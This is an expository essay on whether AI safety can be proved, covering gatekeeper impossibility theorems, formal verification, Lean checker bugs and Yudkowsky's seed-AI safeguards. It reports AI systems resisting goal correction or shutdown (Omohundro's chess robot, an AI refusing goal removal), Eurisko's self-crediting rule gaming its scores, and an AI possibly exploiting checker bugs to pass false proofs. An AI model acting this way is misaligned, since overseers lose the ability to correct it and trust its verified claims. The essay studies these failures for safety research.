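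Every predictor fails on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of roughly a million bits or more. Legg proved that such predictors exist.

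He then proved that nobody can identify such a predictor by mathematics alone. If a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof) contained a proof that some particular predictor had this million-bit ability, a short program could search the system's proofs in order, stop at the first such proof and print the predictor. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, the program needs to contain only the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits. It would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than a million bits, which is impossible by the previous result. Legg estimated that for reasonable formal systems this limit begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

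Legg extended these conclusions to AI systems that learn from rewards, because these systems have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He expected that researchers would come to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. But he also showed that one simple predictor can learn every sequence that a program can write within a time limit that roughly doubles with each new digit. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute, and a superintelligence could far outthink people without ever learning one.

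The theorem concerns power, not friendliness. In 2006, Legg also thought he had sketched a proof that friendliness is unprovable. According to a 2016 post on the blog Nintil, the sketch was not solid. The published theorem did not depend on it and remains valid.

According to a comment on the post by jsevillamol, the argument is roughly that proving an AI is powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which Gödel's kind of reasoning rules out. The commenter replied that one could instead try to prove "if this system is powerful, it is safe". Similarly, a mathematician can prove that if a number ends in 0 then it is even, without knowing whether it does end in 0.

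The reply removes the obstacle that Legg's theorem seemed to create, but nobody has produced such a proof for a general AI. The reader pointed to results about idealised agents that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players is tempted to betray the other. Nintil's author answered that a big gap remained between simple agents in simple situations and a full general intelligence. A proof that covered only powerful systems would also leave out a system that fell just short of the chosen definition of power but could still do great harm. A better proof would show that the system is safe however powerful it turns out to be.

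### A gatekeeper for updates

Somebody or something has to decide whether to accept each change proposed for a self-improving AI. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (October 2026) model this with an automatic gatekeeper. It receives the current program and a proposed update, and must always reach a decision to accept or reject the update. In practice, the gatekeeper might be a set of tests or an AI reviewer. The researchers ask whether such a gatekeeper could accept every real improvement and nothing else.

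The proof that no gatekeeper can accept every improvement and reject every other update uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program scores 0. The proposed update runs the gatekeeper on its own code, then prints 0 if the gatekeeper accepts it and 1 if the gatekeeper rejects it. The gatekeeper therefore either accepts an update that is no better than the current program or rejects one that is better. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own code, guarantees that such an update exists. The argument also works for more realistic measures, as long as the score depends only on what the program does and one possible score is better than another.

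Moser and colleagues also consider the easier task of finding just one improvement in a list that contains at least one. No gatekeeper can always do this either, because the list might consist of the contrary update followed by endless copies of the current program. A gatekeeper that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time does no better, since an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely answer. Keeping the gatekeeper's code secret may stop a particular AI from constructing the update that defeats it, but that update still exists.

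No gatekeeper can both reject every bad update and accept every improvement, but one can meet the first demand alone. It can do so by rejecting everything, or by requiring a proof with each update, which lets some improvements through but misses infinitely many others. For friendliness this is often a good tradeoff, because missing an improvement slows progress, while a single bad update could be impossible to recover from.

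Both guarantees hold again if the gatekeeper checks only a limited number of proposals, and only what each program does within a fixed number of steps. It can then run every proposal up to the step limit and compare the scores. The contrary update no longer works, because it would have to run the gatekeeper inside itself, which takes more steps than the limit allows. The update therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

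But a series of updates that each pass this test can still make the program worse. Suppose that there are six tasks, and that the program initially solves all of them too slowly for the test to notice. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another, as in this example built on the construction by Moser and colleagues:

| Updates accepted | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Score on the test | True score |
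|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gatekeeper accepts every update because the test score rises, while the true score falls by half. This happens without any attempt to deceive. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. A friendliness test that lasted a week would have the same weakness if a series of updates gradually removed good behaviour that showed only after a month.

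In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (October 2026), Lu studied a problem small enough to check completely. An agent had to repair tiny logic programs with four or eight yes-or-no inputs by changing the operations that combined them. An exact verifier compared each attempt with the target program on every possible input. The experiment used no neural network. One version of the agent tried candidate repairs in a fixed order. The other used the same order but remembered each input on which an attempt had failed, and skipped any candidate that would also fail on it.

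Lu compared the two versions in 36,864 paired runs. With eight inputs and all seven operations open to change, the blind version needed an average of 1,094 calls to the verifier, and the version with feedback needed an average of 10.42. Both eventually solved all 2,187 possible targets, so feedback made the search much faster without changing which problems the agent could solve. When the agent could change only the four operations next to the inputs, it could solve just 81 targets with any search method.

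An AI that passes its checks more often may therefore only be getting better at finding what the checker accepts, which does not make the checker's verdicts more trustworthy. Lu also shows that a majority vote over independent checks reduces random errors, but AI judges that tend to make the same mistakes are not independent. Exact checking was feasible here because eight inputs have only 256 combinations, whereas thirty would have more than a billion.

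### When the checker is an AI

Greater intelligence does not remove these limits. Fox argues that an intelligent machine is a physical device, and that according to present physics no physical process can compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time and memory. A superintelligence could check many programs much faster than people, but it could not be right about every program either. Gumbau Mezquita also rejects handing the job to a more capable supervisor, because any AI able to audit a general intelligence would itself be a general intelligence and would need its own auditor.

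Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover a gatekeeper that consults a human, because a human is not a program that always finishes. This does not show that people would do better. If Fox is right about physics, a computer could in principle imitate a reviewer who always answers by a deadline, so the reviewer would presumably misjudge some update too.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion seems too strong. A chess program could keep rewriting the part that searches for good moves while a filter that it cannot alter blocks illegal ones. Its play would keep changing, but a proof about the filter would still hold.

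Human programmers and a seed AI can both refuse to build anything they cannot prove safe. The seed AI might find the proofs faster, but if its successor will act on its own proofs, the seed AI must also justify trusting those proofs, and Löb's theorem is a separate obstacle to doing so.

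## Proving a program friendly: the statement, the assumptions and the checker

People can be sure of a result even if they could not have found or read its proof. This is the human programmers' best answer to the claim that nobody can vouch for a mind far beyond their own. A hard sudoku may take hours to solve, but a child can check the finished grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. A formal proof may likewise take great ingenuity to find, but each of its steps follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a small program called a proof checker can confirm it mechanically.

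Programmers could therefore ask an AI to prove that each program it writes is friendly, and run only the programs whose proofs pass a checker. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the checker can reject a friendly program that lacks a valid proof. Premise 2 requires the programmers to follow the AI's thinking, but with this method they would instead have to trust the statement proved, the assumptions behind the proof, and the checker.

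### Proofs about programs

Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be a list of numbers in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times.

A simple sorting routine starts a new list and inserts the numbers one at a time, placing each just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. To prove the routine correct, the programmer shows that inserting a number this way into an ordered list keeps the list in order and leaves its other numbers unchanged. The new list is in order at the start because it is empty, so it remains in order after each insertion until it contains all the numbers. This proof applies to lists of every length. Testing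 could not cover even every ordering of twenty different numbers, because there are about 2.4 billion billion of them.

In formal verification, someone writes such an argument in a language that a proof checker can process. The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the user wanted the largest number first, the proof is still valid even though the routine doesn't do what the user wanted.

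### The seL4 kernel

Proofs about real software are much longer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. Klein (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C code that seL4 then had. People wrote the proof by hand, and it had 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of code verified. It would have filled some 3,500 printed pages.

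The proof rests on assumptions, which the developers set out in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, which programmers write in the processor's own instructions, are correct.
- The 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No other device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
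- Information can leak only through channels that the model includes.

The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false. The model leaves out timing, and one program can sometimes learn a secret from how long another takes to run. Their proof that secrets do not leak therefore holds only for the channels in the model. They have dropped other assumptions. Klein had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct, but on some processors the developers now verify the compiler's output instead. In August 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that, on 64-bit Arm processors, seL4 isolates the applications running on it from one another.

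The seL4 developers report that they have found no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In the same period they found small defects in every class of code that the proof did not cover, including the start-up code and the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware. This is good evidence that proof works for the code it covers and that the remaining defects are concentrated in the rest.

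### The Riemann hypothesis

The people who verified seL4 wrote the proof themselves, but in November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof that nobody understood. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge said that a printout would be far too long for any human to check.

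Lean uses a large program to translate what a person or an AI has written into elementary steps, and a small one, called the kernel, to check each step. Nobody has to trust the large program, because the kernel should reject a wrong step wherever it came from. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

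The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gave four grounds for their "full confidence":

1. Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file of elementary steps.
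3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the file.

People needed to understand only the statement, which fits on one line. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof extremely likely to be correct but said no human understood it yet. A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed it by computer. The Lean community had not needed this version to be sure of the result.

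Human referees have been less sure of much shorter proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% certain of it, according to Xataka. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took until 2014.

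### A formal statement of friendliness

A proof of friendliness would need an exact statement to prove, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could write one. In a 2010 essay on the website of the think tank IEET, he criticised what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He argued that even if somebody proved that AI systems with a certain architecture always achieve a goal G, people might have no way to turn the everyday idea of friendliness into a precise G. He thought that people grasp human values much more through experience and empathy than through explicit rules, and that an AI would probably learn them best by interacting with people. But he conceded that it is hard to give guarantees about this kind of learning.

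The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and adds up 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever that sum has a finite value. A standard procedure extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s where the function equals zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib's version also has to exclude s = 1 explicitly, because Lean requires the function to have some value there.

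Mathematicians agree on this statement because every term in it has a definition that they can trace back to arithmetic, and they do not have to agree about what is good for anyone. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal version more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. In the same project they proved a classical theorem about primes, which they probably could not have done if the underlying definitions had contained a serious mistake. By contrast, nobody can trace "harm" or "benefit" back to arithmetic, people disagree about how to apply the words, and there are no established theorems about friendliness to test a draft against.

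Formal statements go wrong even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers with n at least 3. This version is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other statements are too long to take in at a glance. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. OpenAI released roughly 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

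Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement of the classification is right is that an AI system proved it. The same evidence would be misleading for friendliness. A misstated theorem is often false, as with the faulty version of Fermat, and so has no valid proof. But a specification that leaves out a requirement is easier to satisfy than the complete one. The routine that returns an empty list provably solves half of the sorting problem. Similarly, a machine that keeps people blissful in jars might provably satisfy a draft definition of friendliness. An easy proof might be a reason to look for what the definition had missed.

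Exact statements of narrower requirements are still useful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to rediscover 21 known bugs in four software projects by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out for itself which rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. For a self-improving AI, such a rule might be that no update may alter the code that lets people shut it down. A proof of this would not show that the AI is friendly, but it would guarantee something that people want and can state.

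### Assumptions about the world

Goertzel also objected that mathematical computers do not exist in the real world. A proof about a physical computer relies on the laws of physics, and people's understanding of those laws sometimes changes radically, which might make the proof irrelevant. He added that aliens might be waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before coming to eat everyone. No formal proof can exclude this, and nobody can sensibly estimate the odds.

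New physics is not much of a threat for an ordinary chip, because a new theory would have to agree with the old one about how existing chips behave, just as relativity left engineers' calculations about bridges intact. The seL4 developers had to model a processor and its memory, but they did not need a theory of everything. But engineers can be wrong about their own hardware even if the physics doesn't change. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could repeatedly read rows of a memory chip and so flip bits in neighbouring rows that it had never written to. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human attacker at finding such differences between a chip and its formal model.

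Friendliness also requires a much bigger model than a kernel does, because it depends on what happens to people. A kernel's specification can be limited to the computer, but a proof about outcomes would need a formal account of people's bodies and societies. Yudkowsky and colleagues avoid part of this by asking only for a guarantee of what the AI is trying to do. A proof of that could in principle leave out everything outside the computer. But the AI's criterion would still have to refer to people, and someone would have to show that the machine's representation of people corresponded to them.

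Goertzel doubted that a practical AI could have a provable goal even if someone solved these problems. His research experience, rather than a proof, led him to think a system would need a good deal of fundamental unpredictability to reach high general intelligence on realistic hardware. He saw one of his own designs, GOLEM, as a possible path to provable safety, but it would need far too much computing power to build. An unpredictable system can still have provable limits. For example, a chess program can be proved to make only legal moves even if no one can predict which moves it will choose.

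### Trusting the checker

A checker is also a program and may have bugs. Yampolskiy (2017), in *What Are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques*, argues that this leads to an infinite regress, because every verifier, whether a program, a person or a community of mathematicians, has to be verified by something else. On this view, checking a proof can make people more confident but never certain.

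Lean's kernel failed in this way in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and the kernel accepted the disproof. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one part of certain complicated definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

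Nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, but the version used was a week old. The disproof exploited both checkers' bugs at once. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Two independent checkers are unlikely to miss the same honest mistake, but they give less protection against an AI that searches for a false proof both will accept.

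Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with proofs of their own. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote a checker called con-leche under close human supervision and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still make con-leche go wrong, so the supervisor, Joachim Breitner, used AI to translate it into another programming language and prove that the translation follows the same method. Compiler faults could now let a false proof past both checkers only if they occurred in both languages. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

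The checking is still partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But for a false theorem to be accepted, the official kernel would need a hidden flaw that let through a false proof about con-leche, and con-leche would need a flaw that let through the theorem. Yampolskiy's regress does not stop and, as he argues, never reaches certainty. But it leads back to set theory and a few compilers, and does not require an ever more intelligent verifier at each stage. The remaining doubt is small compared with the others, and seL4's developers advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about the hardware assumptions instead.

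*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 Lean checkers in a public collection. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. An unfriendly superintelligence would have a motive to do so, which is a reason to run its proofs through many checkers and keep those checkers out of its reach.

### Whether to wait for a proof

Some critics thought that researchers should not wait for a proof. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala warned that a friendliness proof may be wrong, and that a working system would contain compromises and errors the proof did not cover. Sotala preferred a 40% chance of a method that is 40% safe, which gives a 16% overall chance of a good result, to a 10% chance of complete safety. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considered a sudden takeover by a single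 machine unlikely. He thought that even if one happened, the machine's creators would have only a remote chance of constraining it through a provably friendly design.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the first of these posts that complete safety had never been the aim. He was worried about small risks that an AI runs again and again. If each self-modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption in a million modifications is about 63%. In a billion modifications, at least one corruption is practically certain. A method that its inventor thinks is 40% safe may therefore have almost no chance of working.

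A single proof that covered every modification would avoid this accumulation. A mistake in the proof might make the whole plan fail, but the chance of a mistake would not grow with each change. This is why Yudkowsky wanted something close to proof even though he denied that it would be perfectly safe. Sotala's alternative still had some value, since separate safeguards could catch some failures and nobody had a proof to use instead.

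### Guaranteed safe AI

More recent proposals rely on AI to supply the proofs. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that the only guaranteed way to control a general AI is to build it so that it provably meets human-specified requirements. An untrusted AI could write a program and its proof, and people would run the program only after a simple checker had confirmed the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would also design hardware that runs only programs with valid proofs. For trained networks, they hope to use interpretability tools to extract what a network has learned and rebuild it as ordinary code that is easier to verify. They trust these barriers because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible.

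*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For an AI that runs a city's water supply, the model would cover the pumps, the pipes and the demand for water, and the specification might limit how often the pressure may drop below a safe level.

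The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, so the model can include uncertainty about demand, or even about which of several scientific theories is correct. This partly answers Goertzel's objection that physics changes. It does not help with possibilities that nobody thought to put in the model, and the probability in the proof is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. The example also shows that such a specification is much narrower than friendliness, because people could verify every requirement for the water supply and learn nothing about how the AI would behave if it were running the world.

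In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can protect people from the threats that worry them most. To prove that an AI's designs will never cause a pandemic, for instance, researchers would need to model how new molecules and organisms affect human bodies in far more detail than anyone can now. They would also need real-world measurements that nobody has. Dickson does not expect AI to improve such models enough before the dangers arrive.

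AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but that alone does not answer Dickson, who was concerned mainly with the models. His criticism is much stronger against guarantees about biology or society than against guarantees about software, because engineers design software and can often change it to fit the model.

### What AI has verified so far

Most of the progress has come in software. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% of those in Lean.

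A year later, Claude was proving properties of software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the model proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, about 900 times as many as the original proof of seL4 (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

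According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They establish that, on a model of one type of processor running Linux, a program will exit normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. A library that always gave the wrong answer could still satisfy that specification.

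Google DeepMind proved something stronger about the encryption library of the messaging application Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, researchers and AI agents drafted the specifications together and produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the encryption. The agents then wrote 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program does what it should, instruction by instruction, and flagged 1% of the code for people to review. Encryption suits this method because cryptographers have already worked out exactly what the program must compute. When a specification is that clear, AI can do most of the proving, and people can focus on checking that it is proving the right thing.

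Proofs about trained networks cover much smaller systems. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved that most of the networks never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers a continuous range of distances and speeds, which no finite set of tests could cover. But each network has only a few inputs, and the researchers could write the requirement in terms of them.

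In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then proved lower limits on how often the networks would answer correctly. They shortened the proofs by working out how each network did the task, because running it on every possible input soon becomes impractical. More faithful explanations gave tighter limits, but small errors that the researchers could not explain added up and weakened the limits.

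They identified these accumulating errors as a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks. If researchers can overcome it, an AI could explain a network too big for people to understand. People would not have to trust the explanation, because a wrong one would yield a weak limit or no valid proof.

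## How a seed AI is meant to preserve its own friendliness

A proof checker protects people even if the AI that supplies the proofs is hostile to them. The seed-AI proposal requires more trust, because it depends on an AI that wants its next version to be friendly and does most of the checking itself. Its supporters have to explain why an AI would want this, and how an AI that guards its goals could still let people correct a goal they had specified wrongly.

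### Why an AI would guard its goals

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one for usefulness. One new rule soon had nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team found that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. The rules could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard the team might add, so the team blocked the rules from changing a small part of the program.

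Yudkowsky recounts this episode in *Creating Friendly AI*. He expected Lenat's solution to work for a young AI, but not for a mature one with full access to its own code. If such an AI stops wanting to be friendly, he wrote, the programmers have already lost. He therefore advised them to build an AI that sees harmful changes to its goals as undesirable, instead of trying to block goal changes.

Yudkowsky's example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not want to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), Yudkowsky added that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. In later retellings, Gandhi is offered the pill. In the version that erratio posted on the forum LessWrong, the pill makes murder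 seem acceptable but leaves Gandhi's other values unchanged. He refuses it because he judges his future conduct by the values he has now.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly all advanced AI systems would protect their goals in this way unless their designers took steps to prevent it. The argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep making paperclips.

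*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, lists three exceptions. An AI could have the odd goal of having a different goal. It could delete part of a very long description of its goals to save memory, if it never expected to need that part. Or it could give itself a desire for revenge and let its enemies see this, to deter them from attacking.

The desire for revenge is most relevant to friendliness, because an AI facing a threat might protect people best by becoming less friendly. Erratio raises a similar problem by asking whether Gandhi should take the pill that would make him willing to kill if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete an unfriendly AI. Keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, but an AI that keeps its goal for that reason will give it up when doing so would better achieve that goal.

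### Letting people correct the goal

Omohundro presented goal protection mainly as a danger. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess would resist being switched off or reprogrammed, because it could then win no more games. Yudkowsky describes an AI whose programmers want to remove one of its three goals. The AI predicts that it will pursue all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees. It judges both futures by its three current goals, so it refuses.

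Yudkowsky's solution begins by dividing the programmers' task into content, acquisition and structure. Content is what the AI needs in order to decide a particular case correctly, such as whether to tell a lie that would spare someone's feelings. Acquisition is the ability to learn such things, and structure is whatever makes the AI want to learn them. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but anyone who builds a general intelligence has to solve it anyway. Only the designers of friendly AI had to work out structure. If they got it right, the AI would want to find and correct their mistakes about content.

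The main structural idea is "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its present goals as a fallible description of something outside itself and the programmers' statements as evidence about what that description should be. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of satisfying the AI's current description of friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that both are true is then only 81%. Because the description may be wrong, the AI has a reason to keep asking questions and to avoid doing anything that would stop people from answering them.

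Yudkowsky worked out how much an answer should count. In his example, the AI thinks at first that a plan has a 90% chance of being friendly. It expects its programmers to react with these probabilities:

| | They approve | They object | They do not comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is friendly | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% |
| The plan is unfriendly | 1% | 90% | 9% |

The AI's estimated probability that the plan is friendly rises to 99.86% if the programmers approve and falls to about 0.1% if they object. If they say nothing, it rises slightly, to 95.24%, because they are more likely to comment on a bad plan than on a good one.

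These results hold only if the AI's beliefs about its programmers are accurate. If the plan were too subtle for them to judge, they might approve it 80% of the time whether it was friendly or not. Their approval would then be no evidence of friendliness, and the AI's estimate should stay at 90%. An AI that still trusted them as before would raise its estimate to 99.86% and go ahead. As the AI becomes more intelligent, more of its plans are likely to be too subtle for its programmers to judge, so it also has to learn when to stop relying on their approval.

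External reference also removes the incentive for the kind of cheating that arose with Eurisko's rule. If an AI's aim is to satisfy whatever its memory contains under the heading "friendliness", it can replace the contents with something easy. If its aim is to satisfy one fixed description, it has no reason to replace the contents, but it will resist corrections. An AI with external reference treats the description as a hypothesis about what friendliness is, so it can accept corrections, and it gains nothing by tampering because changing the description doesn't change friendliness itself.

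### Treating code as evidence

Programmers can also make mistakes in the code that determines how the AI learns its goals. Yudkowsky therefore extended the idea to the AI's whole design and called the result "causal validity semantics". Under this approach, the AI treats a line of its code as evidence that a programmer once thought it should have that line, not as authoritative merely because it is there.

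A typing error shows how this works. If someone sets out to type "friendly" and finds "frq" on the screen, they delete the q and carry on, because the letter came from a slip and not from their plan. The AI would examine itself in a similar way:

1. It traces part of its design back through the programmer's keystrokes to the programmer's intention and the reasoning behind it.
2. It looks for a point where something interfered, such as a typing error, a bug, a false belief or a prejudice.
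3. It rewrites the part as the programmer would have written it without the interference.

The AI could even give up causal validity semantics in this way if its programmers came to regret the whole approach for good reasons.

Yudkowsky uses a series of imaginary conversations to show why he thought an AI needed these safeguards. A programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If the AI's goals are fixed, it rejects the programmer's objection because changing its goals would mean fewer copies. If its goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goals, it offers to rewire the programmer's brain. With causal validity semantics, it accepts the correction, but only after it has converted the Midwest. It learns to ask before it starts only after further training.

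The approach is partly circular, because the AI uses standards it got from people to judge whether those standards are sound. Yudkowsky admitted that some of this circularity might be impossible to remove. He hoped that an AI with many interlocking principles would notice an arbitrary one, since the others would not support it, but in 2001 he called this conclusion "still very tentative". The method should work well against isolated errors. It is much less reassuring about an error that affects most of the principles at once, because the AI would then be relying on flawed principles to find it.

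### Safeguards that the AI accepts

Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, but he thought that a mature AI would have to agree to them. A friendly AI assessing another, untested AI would presumably recommend precautions. If it has no bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same precautions for itself. He argued that people have this bias because they evolved, and that a designed AI need not have it. It is harder to assume that today's language models lack the bias, because they learn from text that people wrote.

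One such precaution is a "flight recorder", which would preserve every state of the AI's mind so people could search the record later with better tools. Yudkowsky expected this to be very expensive. In a cheaper version, the AI would help build a subsystem that writes a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI cannot alter. A decision to hide something would then be on record before the AI could carry it out. He noted that this works only if the decision shows up in the summary and a person recognises it.

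"Wisdom tournaments" prepare the AI for problems that nobody foresaw. If it handles a problem well because its programmers warned it, they learn little about how it will handle a surprise. A tournament has three steps:

1. The AI takes a problem that it can already solve.
2. It works out what it would have done without the programmers' help, or with false information, bugs in its code or an urge to kill.
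3. If it would have failed, it looks for a general principle that would have led to the right answer, and adopts it. The principle must be one that it could have had at the time, without knowing the answer.

A simulation of a hostile AI that is detailed enough to be useful may itself be a hostile AI, and Yudkowsky was not sure how to avoid this. His best idea was for the AI to imagine the flawed version's thoughts while reacting to each with its own normal judgement, so that it could stop if the imagined version began to plan an escape. He also wanted two layers of protection, and would have abandoned tournaments, perhaps permanently, if the first layer ever failed. The AI also marks its own answers in steps 2 and 3, so if it is wrong about which answer is right, practice will make it reach the wrong answer more reliably.

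"Controlled ascent" is meant for an AI that begins to improve too fast. How quickly it improves depends on its computing power and its skill at programming, so it might take off before the programmers have finished teaching it friendliness. Yudkowsky proposed a counter that goes up by one with every improvement the AI makes to itself. The programmers regularly confirm that they have looked at the changes so far, which resets the count. For an AI that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, he suggested these limits:

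| Improvements that nobody has reviewed | Response |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts itself down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down |

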